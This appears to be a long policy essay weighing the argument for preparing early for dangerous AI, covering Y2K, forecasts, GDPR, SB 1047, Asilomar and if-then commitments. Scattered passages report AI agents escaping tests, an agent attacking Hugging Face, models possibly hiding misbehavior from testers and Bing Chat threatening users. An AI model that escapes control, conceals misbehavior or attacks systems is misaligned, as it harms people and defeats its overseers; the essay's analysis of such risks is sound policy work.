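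The incidents of 2026 did not settle the dispute, because agents that escape their tests and do limited damage fit both sides' expectations. Barnett and his co-founders had expected AI to pass through a stage at which it could sometimes resist control but could not take over, which would give people time to find and fix problems. Such incidents fit Yudkowsky's view as well. A better test would be whether the fixes last. If ordinary trial and error works, serious incidents per million tasks should fall as models become more capable, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, safeguards that held for one generation should fail on a later one. The recorded rate could also fall because models learned to hide misbehavior, so testers with good access would have to do the counting.

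### What can and cannot be tested

Part of the lead-time argument is a rule for deciding under uncertainty rather than a prediction. A family that insures its house has not made a mistake just because the house never burns down. The insurance may still be a bad purchase, but showing that requires comparing its price with the odds of a fire.

The premises are factual claims, and people can test them without waiting for a catastrophe.

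| Premise | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Preparation takes years | A government builds a regulator that can find and stop a dangerous model within a few months |
| Persuasive evidence comes too late | Legislatures respond to minor incidents with laws that work well before any serious harm |
| The harm would be large and hard to reverse | Models with their safeguards removed add little danger in trials, and people regularly regain control of escaped systems |
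| Some preparation is useful in advance | Safeguards and test methods built for one generation of models prove useless for the next |

The charge that the argument cannot be proved wrong does apply to advocates who name a year, see it pass without the harm, and then name a later year with the same confidence. The lead-time argument makes this easy because the head start it calls for is the same length whatever the date of the harm, so someone can always say that the harm might come within the next five years.

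Moving a predicted date is reasonable if the evidence has changed, but years without a catastrophe should also reduce people's confidence in the danger. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that AI carries a 20% chance of catastrophe each year or no chance at all. After five years without a catastrophe, her belief in the danger should fall from 50% to 25%. If the danger were instead a 1% chance each year, her belief should fall only to 49%. A few quiet years can therefore weaken a warning of imminent disaster, but they are almost no evidence against a small annual risk, which has to be tested with other evidence.

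### The preparedness paradox and the year 2000

Because of the preparedness paradox, a quiet outcome alone does not show whether preparation averted a danger or the danger was never real. A better test is to find places that prepared very little and see whether they suffered more. The year 2000 computer problem, or Y2K, came close to providing such a test.

Early programmers often stored years as two digits to save memory, so a computer might read 2000 as 1900. By the late 1990s people feared failures in systems ranging from payrolls to elevators. *The Y2K scare* (Quiggin 2005) compared countries that spent heavily on repairs with countries that did little. Quiggin, an Australian economist, had publicly doubted the danger in 1999, so he had a position to defend. The American figures in the table come from *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology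 Problem that defended the spending.

| Place | Preparation | Reported problems |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $100 billion | Late Medicare payments, double billing by some card companies, a degraded spy satellite system |
| Australia | About A$12 billion | Nothing worse than wrong dates from bus ticket machines |
| Italy | National body first met in February 1999; repairs only to critical systems | No serious failures |
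| Eastern Europe | Almost none | No serious failures; a Slovenian magazine printed the wrong date |

Experts had expected otherwise. The Los Angeles Times' *Y2K Problems Abroad Could Hurt U.S., Study Finds* reported that the Senate committee was particularly concerned in September 1999 about breakdowns in China, Russia and Italy. Some official and private bodies advised against travel to the least prepared countries.

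Small organizations provide a second comparison. Many American small businesses and schools had made no repairs but had few problems when they reopened in January. In surveys before the new year, over 70% of companies said they had already had Y2K failures, which the public had barely noticed. The bug was evidently real, but most organizations could repair the damage after it happened. Quiggin calls this policy "fix on failure", and he would have combined it with thorough advance repairs to the few systems that could not be allowed to stop.

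He also argues that people could have known this by mid-1999. The consulting firm Gartner had estimated that 35% of failures would occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many afterward. Many organizations, some badly prepared, had already begun their 2000 financial year without a critical failure. Early in the year, forecasters expected 2–3% of the chips built into machines to fail, but tests in the last quarter put the rate at 0.001%, at least two thousand times lower.

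The Senate committee gave several reasons why the unprepared countries escaped. Some did a lot of work in the last two months, using tools and experience from countries that had started earlier. Multinational companies repaired their foreign offices and pressed their host countries to act. Other organizations switched to manual operation, kept extra staff on duty or simply set their clocks back. Quiggin replies that if countries could adopt other countries' solutions so cheaply, Australia should have done the same. This is a strong argument about Australia, but it can't apply to every country, because somebody had to develop the tools first.

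Governments also under-reported failures. The committee found that 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the international monitoring center, although reliable news services had reported some in those countries. Its chairman, Robert Bennett, said in Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* that many people abroad were too embarrassed to talk about their problems. Small failures such as faulty invoices could have gone unreported for this reason, but a national blackout would be hard to hide.

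The comparison cannot show what would have happened if nobody had repaired anything, because Italy did fix critical systems and software companies sold corrected programs everywhere. Communications of the ACM, a computing journal, judged that serious disruption could have occurred without the progress of the last six months. The evidence suggests that the most important repairs may well have been necessary and that much of the additional spending was wasted.

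There is no equally good test for AI. Everyone knew exactly when the Y2K problem would strike, as Australia's Treasury pointed out at the time (quoted in The Canberra Times, *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour*). Dangerous AI has no such date when people could count the failures. An unprepared country might also suffer no harm until a catastrophe struck everyone, and waiting to fix problems until they occur works only if people can recover from them. But people can make smaller comparisons, such as testing the same model with and without its safeguards.

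### Eight predictions

The predictions below are public, come from well-known people or groups, and can be at least partly checked by December 2026. The selection deliberately includes successes and failures from both sides, so it cannot show which side forecasts better.

| Side | Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocate | Singularity Institute (now MIRI), 2001 | Smarter-than-human AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Wrong |
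| Advocate | Yudkowsky, 2022 | At least a 16% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025 | It did so in July 2025 |
| Advocate | Amodei, July 2023 | Within two to three years, a substantial risk that AI would enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks | Disputed; no such attack is publicly known |
| Advocate | Elon Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest human, probably in 2025 | Wrong, though AI has since solved problems that defeated the best mathematicians |
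| Skeptic | LeCun, January 2022 | A model trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the objects on it | Wrong; chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 |
| Skeptic | Superforecasters (people with excellent forecasting records), 2022 | Olympiad gold in about 2035 | Wrong by ten years |
| Skeptic | Bryan Caplan, economist, January 2023 | No AI would get A's on five of six of his exams by January 2029 | GPT-4 got an A two months later, and Caplan said he expected to lose |
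| Skeptic | Gary Marcus, cognitive scientist, April 2024 | Offered to bet $1 million that Musk was wrong about 2025 | Right |

In these examples, the skeptics wrongly predicted that AI would not soon do particular tasks, and the advocates gave dates that were too early for AI that surpasses people in general. Caplan made his bet with Matthew Barnett, who later co-wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Barnett was right about capabilities but still rejects the prediction of catastrophe, so being right about capabilities does not settle whether catastrophe will follow.

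Only Amodei's prediction was about harm. In May 2025 Anthropic put stronger safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon. Critics are frustrated because the absence of an attack could mean that Amodei exaggerated the danger, that an attack is still to come, or that safeguards prevented one.

Experiments can help separate these explanations. In the summer of 2025 the research group Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks like those needed to make a virus. Of those with access to AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on several individual tasks. The completion rates count against Amodei's prediction for the models of mid-2025, but later models are much more capable, so researchers would have to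 repeat the trial to keep the evidence current.

The superforecasters' prediction came from a tournament that also asked about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the short-term questions in 2025 and found that both superforecasters and subject experts had underestimated AI progress. It also found no relationship between participants' accuracy on those questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Short-term accuracy is therefore little help in deciding whose estimates of catastrophic risk to believe.

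Bets could make people commit to their predictions, but a bet on catastrophe is hard to arrange because the winner may never be able to collect. Two readers discussed a solution in the comments on the repost of Barnett and his co-founders' essay. The skeptic would pay the advocate $1,000 up front, and the advocate would repay $2,000, adjusted for stock market growth, at the end of 2034 if money still mattered.

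These terms favor the advocate only if she sees more than a 50% chance that AI will have killed everyone or made money worthless by then. If she thought the chance was 10%, she would agree to repay at most $1,111. But the skeptic sees a 25% chance of not being repaid for ordinary reasons, so he would need at least $1,333, and no bet could suit them both. Bets of this kind can test people who are confident of disaster, but not the more moderate advocates on whom the lead-time argument mostly relies.

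### Small chances of vast harm

Etzioni compared planning for unlikely AI catastrophes to Pascal's wager, and the comparison points to a weakness in simple expected-value reasoning. Suppose a lobbyist claims that some device has a one-in-ten-billion chance of ending human history, and that 10¹⁶ people would otherwise live in the future. Multiplying the two gives a million expected deaths, which could justify almost any expense, even though nobody could test a probability that small.

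People can also tell such stories about nearly anything. Noahpinion's *My thoughts on AI safety* gives the examples of genetic engineering, and of social media and video games so absorbing that people stop having children. Universal literacy and lower child mortality may already be leading humanity to dwindle. A society that avoided every invention that could conceivably cause a catastrophe would invent nothing.

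The most direct reply is that informed estimates of the risk from AI are not tiny. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. With roughly 8.2 billion people alive today, even the lower figure means about 31 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. These are opinions about an event with no precedent, and a skeptic may reasonably give them little weight. But they are far above one in ten billion and similar to the probabilities of events people ordinarily insure against.

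A measure's value also depends on how much it changes the risk, which it might even increase. Strict rules in one country could slow a dangerous project, or they could let a more careless rival take the lead. When the supposed chance of a benefit is one in ten billion, nobody can tell whether it outweighs an equally remote chance of harm. A proponent should therefore have some evidence that the measure helps, and most arguments like Pascal's wager lack it.

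Some philosophers would ignore probabilities below a threshold, but it is hard to choose the period to which the threshold should apply. A 1% risk over a century is less than one in three million on any given day, so a government that ignored daily risks below one in a million would never act on it.

Governments have handled at least one unlikely catastrophe sensibly. In 1998 NASA set out to find 90% of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometer wide within ten years. By 2011 astronomers had found about 911 of an estimated 981, and none of those they found was going to hit the Earth in the next century. The search cost little compared with the possible harm, had a clear target, and gave people reason to worry less. AI is harder to survey, because astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path decades ahead and nobody can make a comparable prediction about a future model.

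### A version that could fail

An advocate can answer Andreessen's question by writing down in advance what would change the plan. A government agency asking for money to prepare for dangerous AI might publish terms like these (the figures are illustrative).

1. The agency estimates a 5% chance that AI will cause irreversible harm costing $10 trillion by the end of 2031, and expects preparation to take longer than the warning.
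2. It will cut the program if new models, tested without safeguards, repeatedly give novices no useful help with dangerous laboratory work, and if outside testers with full access find fewer serious attempts to evade control in each new generation.
3. It will also cut the program if an exercise shows that officials can identify and halt a dangerous model within a month.
4. Reviewers will decide in January 2029 whether to renew, shrink or end the program.
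5. Total spending will not exceed $10 billion before the review.

The tests must be able to detect a problem. Testers can check this by secretly training some models to misbehave and seeing how many they catch. Suppose they catch 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 10% of safe ones. A clean result would then reduce a 20% estimated chance that a model is dangerous to about 3%, whereas the weak review described earlier reduced it only to 18%. A model trained to misbehave may be easier to catch than one that developed the behavior by itself, so the actual reduction could be smaller.

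The spending limit follows from

M = p × r × D

where p is the probability of the harm, r is the share of the risk that the program would remove and D is the damage. With a 5% probability, a 2% reduction and $10 trillion in damage, M is $10 billion. A skeptic who puts the probability at 0.1% would allow $200 million. If the review lowered the agency's estimate to 1%, its own limit would fall to $2 billion. Because D is a fixed sum, nobody can raise the limit by imagining a larger catastrophe.

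The agency's staff would still have reasons to conclude that the danger had not diminished. Quiggin describes a similar bias before 2000, when people who argued against Y2K repairs risked being blamed for any failure, while people who overspent could credit the repairs if nothing failed. He suggests giving someone the official job of arguing against the consensus, as the Catholic Church's "devil's advocate" once argued against proposed saints. He also wants governments to evaluate preventive programs afterward. That hardly happened with Y2K. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin observed in *Y2K* that almost nobody on either side had changed their mind.

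## The costs of regulating too early

A spending limit caps what a government can waste on its own preparations, but a law also burdens everyone who has to obey it, and that burden appears in no budget. Critics therefore charge that lead-time reasoning serves as an excuse for premature regulation. They make three independent claims: early rules require the wrong things, they favor large companies, and they prevent benefits that nobody will ever count.

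In the RAND study *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) explain why governments may give these costs too little weight. If a disaster happens, everyone can see that officials failed to prepare, but "one cannot count the innovations that were never pursued."

### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) describes a "dilemma of control". While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. In the lead-time argument, L may grow while a government waits, because every year more people have something to lose from a change.

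The Collingridge dilemma is that a technology's effects are hard to foresee early on, and the technology is hard to change later. Supporters of early action cite the difficulty of changing it later. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026), a paper about whether countries are ready for AI that might be conscious, concludes from the dilemma that governments should build institutions now, while AI designs are still changing. Opponents argue that legislators, like everyone else, can't foresee a new technology's effects. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma and Technological Determinism*, Thierer (2018) complains that scholars who invoke the dilemma call for early control but rarely give a detailed plan. He expects societies to "muddle through" new technologies, as they have before.

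Collingridge recommended making decisions that people could later reverse or correct, rather than early rules or better forecasts. That advice applies to laws as well as machines, because laws also acquire supporters and become hard to change. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. Parliament had heavy steam engines in mind, but a version of the law also covered the first motor cars until Parliament exempted them in 1896.

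Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, finds the dilemma less serious in practice than it sounds. Governments have often controlled new technologies well when the harm came through a familiar mechanism, such as air pollution. They have also done well with reactors and airliners, where a few expert organizations could build in several layers of protection. But he lists AI among the hardest technologies to manage, because the term covers many different activities and a rule for "AI" can easily restrict the wrong ones. This supports the claim that early AI rules will require the wrong things, but it is a much weaker objection to a rule about one specific danger, such as help with making a biological weapon.

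### What Europe's privacy law did to apps

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted in 2016 and applied from May 2018, restricts what companies may do with personal data. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019 for *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022). The table also uses a figure from NBER's summary of the study, *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*.

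| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Apps available, end of 2017 to end of 2018 | Down about 32%, from 2.8 million |
| New apps entering the store | Down 47.2% |
| New apps that became successful | Down more than 40% |
| Consumer surplus (the value users get beyond what they pay), long-run estimate | Down 32% |

The number of successful new apps fell almost as much as total entry, so the missing apps probably included many that people would have liked. Users would have lost little if developers could tell in advance which apps would succeed, because higher costs would then mainly have stopped the failures. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed.

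The study has two main weaknesses as an argument against regulation. It puts no value on privacy, although apps became less intrusive, partly continuing an earlier trend. It also has no unaffected apps to compare against, because the law covers any company that handles Europeans' data. New apps fell by about half in Apple's store too, so a cause specific to Google is unlikely, but something other than the law could still have affected the whole market.

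Some evidence also suggests that GDPR favored large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after the law took effect. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17%, with Google and Facebook gaining share. Most of this effect had disappeared by the end of 2018, though it lasted in advertising. Compliance costs favor large companies because they take up a smaller share of their revenue. If compliance costs $1 million a year, a startup with $2 million in revenue loses half of it, while a company with $1 billion loses 0.1%.

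These results are most relevant to broad AI rules that also apply to small companies, such as Europe's requirements for software that sorts job applications. They are less relevant to laws that cover only a handful of leading developers. GDPR dealt with practices that were already widespread, so the results measure the cost of a demanding law rather than an early one. An early law could impose similar costs and deliver no benefit if the danger never arrived.

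The study would be hard to repeat for the most advanced AI models. Researchers could compare apps launched before and after the law because some 200,000 new ones arrived every quarter, but only a few leading AI models come out each year. Nuclear power may be a better analogy. Parson cites estimates that pollution from coal plants killed 13,200 Americans in 2010, while the Chernobyl disaster will eventually kill about 4,000 people. Wherever safety rules made reactors too expensive to replace coal, the rules may have led to deaths that nobody blamed on them. That doesn't show that the rules were mistaken, since nobody can count the accidents they prevented either.

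### The arguments over SB 1047

All three claims came up in the debate over California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, hire outside auditors each year from 2026 and take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack.

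Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whose image collection ImageNet helped start the deep learning boom, opposed the bill in *Fortune* that August. She argued that developers cannot foresee every misuse of a model and that holding them responsible would make them too cautious. She wrote that the shutdown requirement would discourage companies from sharing models, which would harm the universities and small companies that build on them. She also objected that the bill ignored existing harms such as bias and deepfakes. Li had a stake in the outcome because Andreessen's firm a16z, a leading opponent of the bill, had invested in her company World Labs.

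Andrew Ng objected more generally that governments should regulate applications, not the underlying technology. He argued that an electric motor can go into a blender or a guided bomb, and that nobody can make the motor itself safe in every use. OpenAI wanted federal rules instead of separate state ones.

Supporters replied that the bill would not affect startups or university laboratories, because they don't spend $100 million training a model. After amendments, the shutdown duty applied only to copies under the developer's control, so a company could still release a model for download. Supporters also pointed out that the leading companies had publicly promised to do much of what the bill required. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation of this technology".

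The price threshold resolves Li's direct concern about small developers but only part of her indirect one. A university that relies on a free model from Meta would lose access if Meta stopped releasing its models for fear of liability, whatever the university spent. The supporters could reply that a company should not release a model if it can't do so with reasonable care, particularly since it can't recall the copies. It is unclear how much research would have suffered.

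Later events support the critics on the choice of threshold. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, which performed nearly as well as the leading models. Training it took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold, and DeepSeek put the cost of the final training run at under $6 million. OpenAI had also begun improving its models by letting them reason for longer before answering, which uses computing power that a limit on training does not cover. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold, but the $100 million condition would have remained.

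The veto may also have had a downside. Under the bill, outside audits would have begun in January 2026, about half a year before an OpenAI agent attacked Hugging Face. Nobody knows whether an auditor would have found the weakness.

### Who gains from the rules

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them, for example to keep out competitors. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for state laws that he said were hurting startups. Dario Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a national standard and had supported SB 53, which exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties. He added that startups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so the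 company would gain nothing by harming them.

A year later the company faced nearly the opposite accusation. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

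Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill is weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block anything, and the court would have to consider how an order might harm the developer. Evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the easiest audit. The draft would also override state laws on advanced AI without letting the department set its own standards. Hashim thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research, but that Anthropic's business interests prevailed.

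Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that congressional offices had wanted to see the company's ideas in legislative language and that the draft did not include everything the company wanted. Mowshowitz quotes this reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) and objects that even an opening draft anchors the negotiation. Cimino conceded that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". On 7 December Amodei said that he had not read the draft and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

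Amodei's explanation revived the original charge. *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, reports his account of his lobbying since 2024. He had personally sketched alternative versions of SB 1047, which he said all the big companies hated, and Anthropic had later pushed several states for laws stronger than SB 53. Critics online asked why the head of a private company was designing American law, and some accused him of trying to suppress open models that compete with Anthropic's.

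Self-interest could explain either a strict bill that burdens rivals or a weak one that protects its author, so we can't judge a bill by accusing its author of self-interest. The economist Bruce Yandle described the general problem in 1983. Baptists supported bans on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported them because they sold more illegal liquor on Sundays. The bootleggers' profits had no bearing on whether the Baptists were right. But self-interest is a good reason to read a bill's details closely, since a self-interested author is most likely to shape the exemptions, the choice of auditors and the limits on enforcement.

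Companies also risk legal trouble if they slow down together without a law. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption from antitrust law so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

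Good motives may not help the companies if a court finds that they agreed. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. But public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, and executives can hold the same opinion independently. A law that set the same pace for everyone would avoid the problem, because the companies would not need to agree on anything. The suit is therefore a stronger argument against private arrangements than against regulation.

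### Rules that expire or loosen

Legislators can reduce the harm from an early mistake by exempting small companies, setting an expiry date or letting an agency relax the rules, but each of these remedies has its own weakness.

Exemptions protect startups from fixed costs, but a cheap model can also be dangerous. The best downloadable models are only months behind the leading ones, so a rule that covers only the richest companies may soon fail to cover some models with the capability it was meant to regulate. An agency can lower the exemption threshold as models get cheaper, but each reduction brings more small companies under the rule.

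An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again. The American ban on certain semi-automatic weapons ended in 2004, after ten years, because Congress did not renew it. But in 2006 Congress made permanent 14 of the 16 surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act that were up for renewal.

An expiry date is also risky if the danger is real. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion a year and has a 70% chance of being useless. If a useless rule would otherwise last 20 years, a four-year expiry date cuts the expected waste from $14 billion to $2.8 billion, a saving of $11.2 billion. But there is a 30% chance that the rule is needed, and if Congress has a 20% chance of failing to renew a needed rule, the country has a 6% chance of losing a rule it needs. The expiry date is then worthwhile only if that loss would cost less than about $187 billion. Losing a rule on biased hiring software could plausibly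 cost less than that, but losing a rule that prevents a catastrophe is much less likely to.

Parson prefers to give expert agencies the power to tighten, loosen or redirect controls as they learn more. He acknowledges that this moves some authority away from elected legislators. A skeptic can add that fear of blame would discourage officials from loosening controls, as it discouraged people from questioning Y2K repairs.

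### Asilomar and the loosening of the DNA rules

The best-known test of whether early caution can be undone comes from biology. In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, and some feared they would create a new disease or a bacterium that spread cancer genes. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading researchers asked their colleagues to suspend the most worrying experiments. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched the estimated danger.

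The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and banned several kinds of experiment. Studies soon suggested that the weakened bacteria used in laboratories were very unlikely to cause an epidemic, and the NIH relaxed the guidelines substantially from January 1979. By the early 1980s most experiments were exempt.

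The caution hindered research, but only temporarily. In 1978 a Harvard team trying to make human insulin in bacteria had to fly to a military laboratory in England, because the American rules required the highest containment for work with human genes. The company Genentech built its insulin gene from chemicals, which the rules restricted less, and that year it became the first to make human insulin in bacteria. Patients could buy the insulin in 1982, so the guidelines did not stop the new industry from developing.

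Nobody can be sure that the precautions were necessary. Parson counts the episode as a success but admits that it may have been luck and that the risk assessment may have been little more than a ritual. Still, the episode is encouraging evidence that early rules can be relaxed. In 2014, the US government likewise stopped funding some experiments that make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted that pause in 2017.

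The NIH could change its guidelines without an act of Congress, which had considered more than a dozen bills on the subject and passed none. The scientists who had asked for caution also wanted to get on with their experiments, so they had a strong reason to collect evidence that would justify relaxing the rules, and hardly anyone made money from keeping the rules in place.

By contrast, the European Union adopted rules on genetically modified crops in 1990 and made them stricter in 2001. In 2010, a review of 25 years of EU-funded research concluded that such crops were not inherently riskier than conventionally bred ones. But the rules were hard to relax because they were in legislation, many voters distrusted the crops, and few European farmers or companies stood to gain much from a change.

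AI rules could follow either course. Developers have strong reasons to want looser rules and the money to lobby for them, while auditors who are paid to run mandatory tests may resist. The evidence will also go out of date faster than it did in biology. Once researchers had shown that a laboratory strain of bacteria was safe, they could keep using it. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a reassuring test of one model may not justify relaxing the rules for the next.

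## Preparations that skeptics could accept

Early rules can be hard to loosen, so skeptics have good reason to prefer measures that would be worth keeping even if the feared capability never arrives. A no-regret measure, strictly defined, is worth its full cost even in that case. People also use the term for measures that are merely cheap, but these can still lose money if the danger never comes.

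Let C be a measure's cost, including the burden on companies that have to comply. Let B be its benefit in a world where AI never becomes much more dangerous than it is today. The measure is no-regret if

B ≥ C

If a measure's benefit without the danger (B) is smaller than its cost (C), the measure is a hedge with a net cost of C − B. For example, a government testing team might cost $100 million a year and find ordinary security flaws whose repair is worth $70 million, for a net cost of $30 million a year. Many skeptics would accept this hedge, because few put the probability of danger at exactly zero. Someone who did could reasonably refuse it, but would not have the same reason to refuse a no-regret measure, whose benefit at least covers its cost even without the danger.

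### Six measures

The lead times in the table are rough estimates based on earlier cases. California's SB 53 took a year from proposal to entry into force, Britain's testing institute took thirteen months to publish results, and the EU took more than five years to send its first formal requests to AI companies. The verdicts are judgments that a skeptic could dispute.

| Measure | Benefit without dangerous AI | Extra benefit with it | Lead time saved | Verdict |
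|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Companies learn from one another's failures | Earlier evidence that developers are losing control | About a year | Probably no-regret |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can expose fraud and ordinary safety breaches | Staff can reveal a danger that their employer hides | About a year | No-regret |
| Government testing capacity | Officials find flaws in AI that the public already uses | Officials know which model to halt | About a year | Cheap hedge |
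| Cyber defense | Fewer successful attacks by criminals and spies | Less damage from AI hackers | Months for repairs, over ten years for new encryption | No-regret |
| Biological surveillance | Earlier warning of natural epidemics | Earlier warning of engineered ones | Up to five years | No-regret |
| Authority to gather information | Better enforcement of consumer and security laws | Officials see evidence that companies keep private | One to five years | Cheap hedge |

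Biological surveillance means looking for new outbreaks, for example by testing sewage and hospital samples. The case for it hardly depends on AI. Holden Karnofsky, in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), quotes an estimate that school closures during COVID-19 will cost at least $10 trillion in future earnings, on top of the $13.8 trillion in lost output. If a similar pandemic has a 2% chance of happening each year, a surveillance system costing $5 billion a year would pay for itself by preventing about 1% of the expected loss.

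Skeptics could also accept cyber defense for similar reasons, as the move to post-quantum encryption showed. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that AI is becoming part of the core operation of American power, water and other critical systems faster than anyone can guard against the risks. Even someone who expects nothing worse from AI than malfunctions has a reason to protect those systems.

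Testing capacity and the authority to gather information are harder to justify on ordinary grounds. Officials might leak trade secrets or demand documents they never read. A government that adopts only one of these measures may also get much less than half the benefit of both, because testers without legal authority see only what companies choose to show them, and officials may not understand what they receive if they have no technical staff.

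### Policies that produce evidence

In a 2024 article, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and sixteen co-authors argued that policymakers should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues replied that such demands could become a reason for delay. They said the article's four milestones, which included a list of the ways AI could cause harm, were too vague for anyone to tell when researchers had reached them. They also pointed out that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties the article had not disclosed.

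By July 2025 Bommasani and a larger group had made more specific proposals. They wanted governments to encourage testing before release, make major developers publish more about their safety practices, and collect reports of harm afterward. They also wanted legal protection for outside researchers, who may have to break a company's terms of service to test its safeguards. The group emphasized marginal risk, which is the additional danger AI creates beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. The 2025 trial that compared novices using AI with novices using only the internet measured this kind of risk.

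Such policies are useful whichever side is right, because a reassuring result supports looser rules and a worrying one gives earlier warning. The group included Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist skeptical of predictions of superintelligence. The group acknowledged that tobacco and fossil fuel companies had exploited uncertainty to prevent regulation, much as Casper and colleagues had warned.

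Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because those rules produce the missing information. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, so other researchers could not learn from what went wrong.

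Casper and colleagues list fifteen evidence-seeking goals. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States only one, a government AI institute. They call the downside of registering large models "practically negligible", since the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. That seems fair for a handful of rich developers, but Europe's privacy law showed that compliance can be a heavy burden for small companies. Casper and colleagues also respond to the objection that process rules lead to stricter ones, saying this would happen only if the evidence persuaded policymakers.

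Skeptics who ask in good faith for more evidence of danger can say what evidence would be enough and support efforts to collect it. If skeptics oppose every requirement to disclose test results, the proof they demand may never become public.

### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a specific action if an AI system shows a specific capability. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later joined Anthropic, illustrates it with a six-step example in which AI could help a novice make a weapon of mass destruction.

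1. The developer or regulator chooses a tripwire, a capability that would make extra protection necessary. In the example, a model reaches it if its advice would give a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, more than a 10% chance of success.
2. They name the protections. Determined users must reliably fail to get such advice, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain a copy of the model.
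3. Testers look for the capability. They cannot run the real experiment, so they use harmless substitutes or easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails the easier tasks probably lacks the tripwire capability.
4. They leave a buffer by requiring the protections when tests show that the tripwire is near.
5. If the protections are not ready, the developer delays release, and if necessary further development, until they are.
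6. Outside auditors check the tests and the protections.

People can sign the commitment without changing their forecasts of when the capability will arrive. Those who expect the capability soon will expect the commitment to produce strong protections soon. For those who think it will never arrive, the commitment is a hedge, and they will expect to pay for little more than the tests and any false alarms.

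The buffer has to be long enough, though. If it lasts b months and testers run their tests every i months, a model could cross the warning line just after a test, so the developer can count on only b − i months' notice. The protections will be ready in time only if

b − i ≥ L

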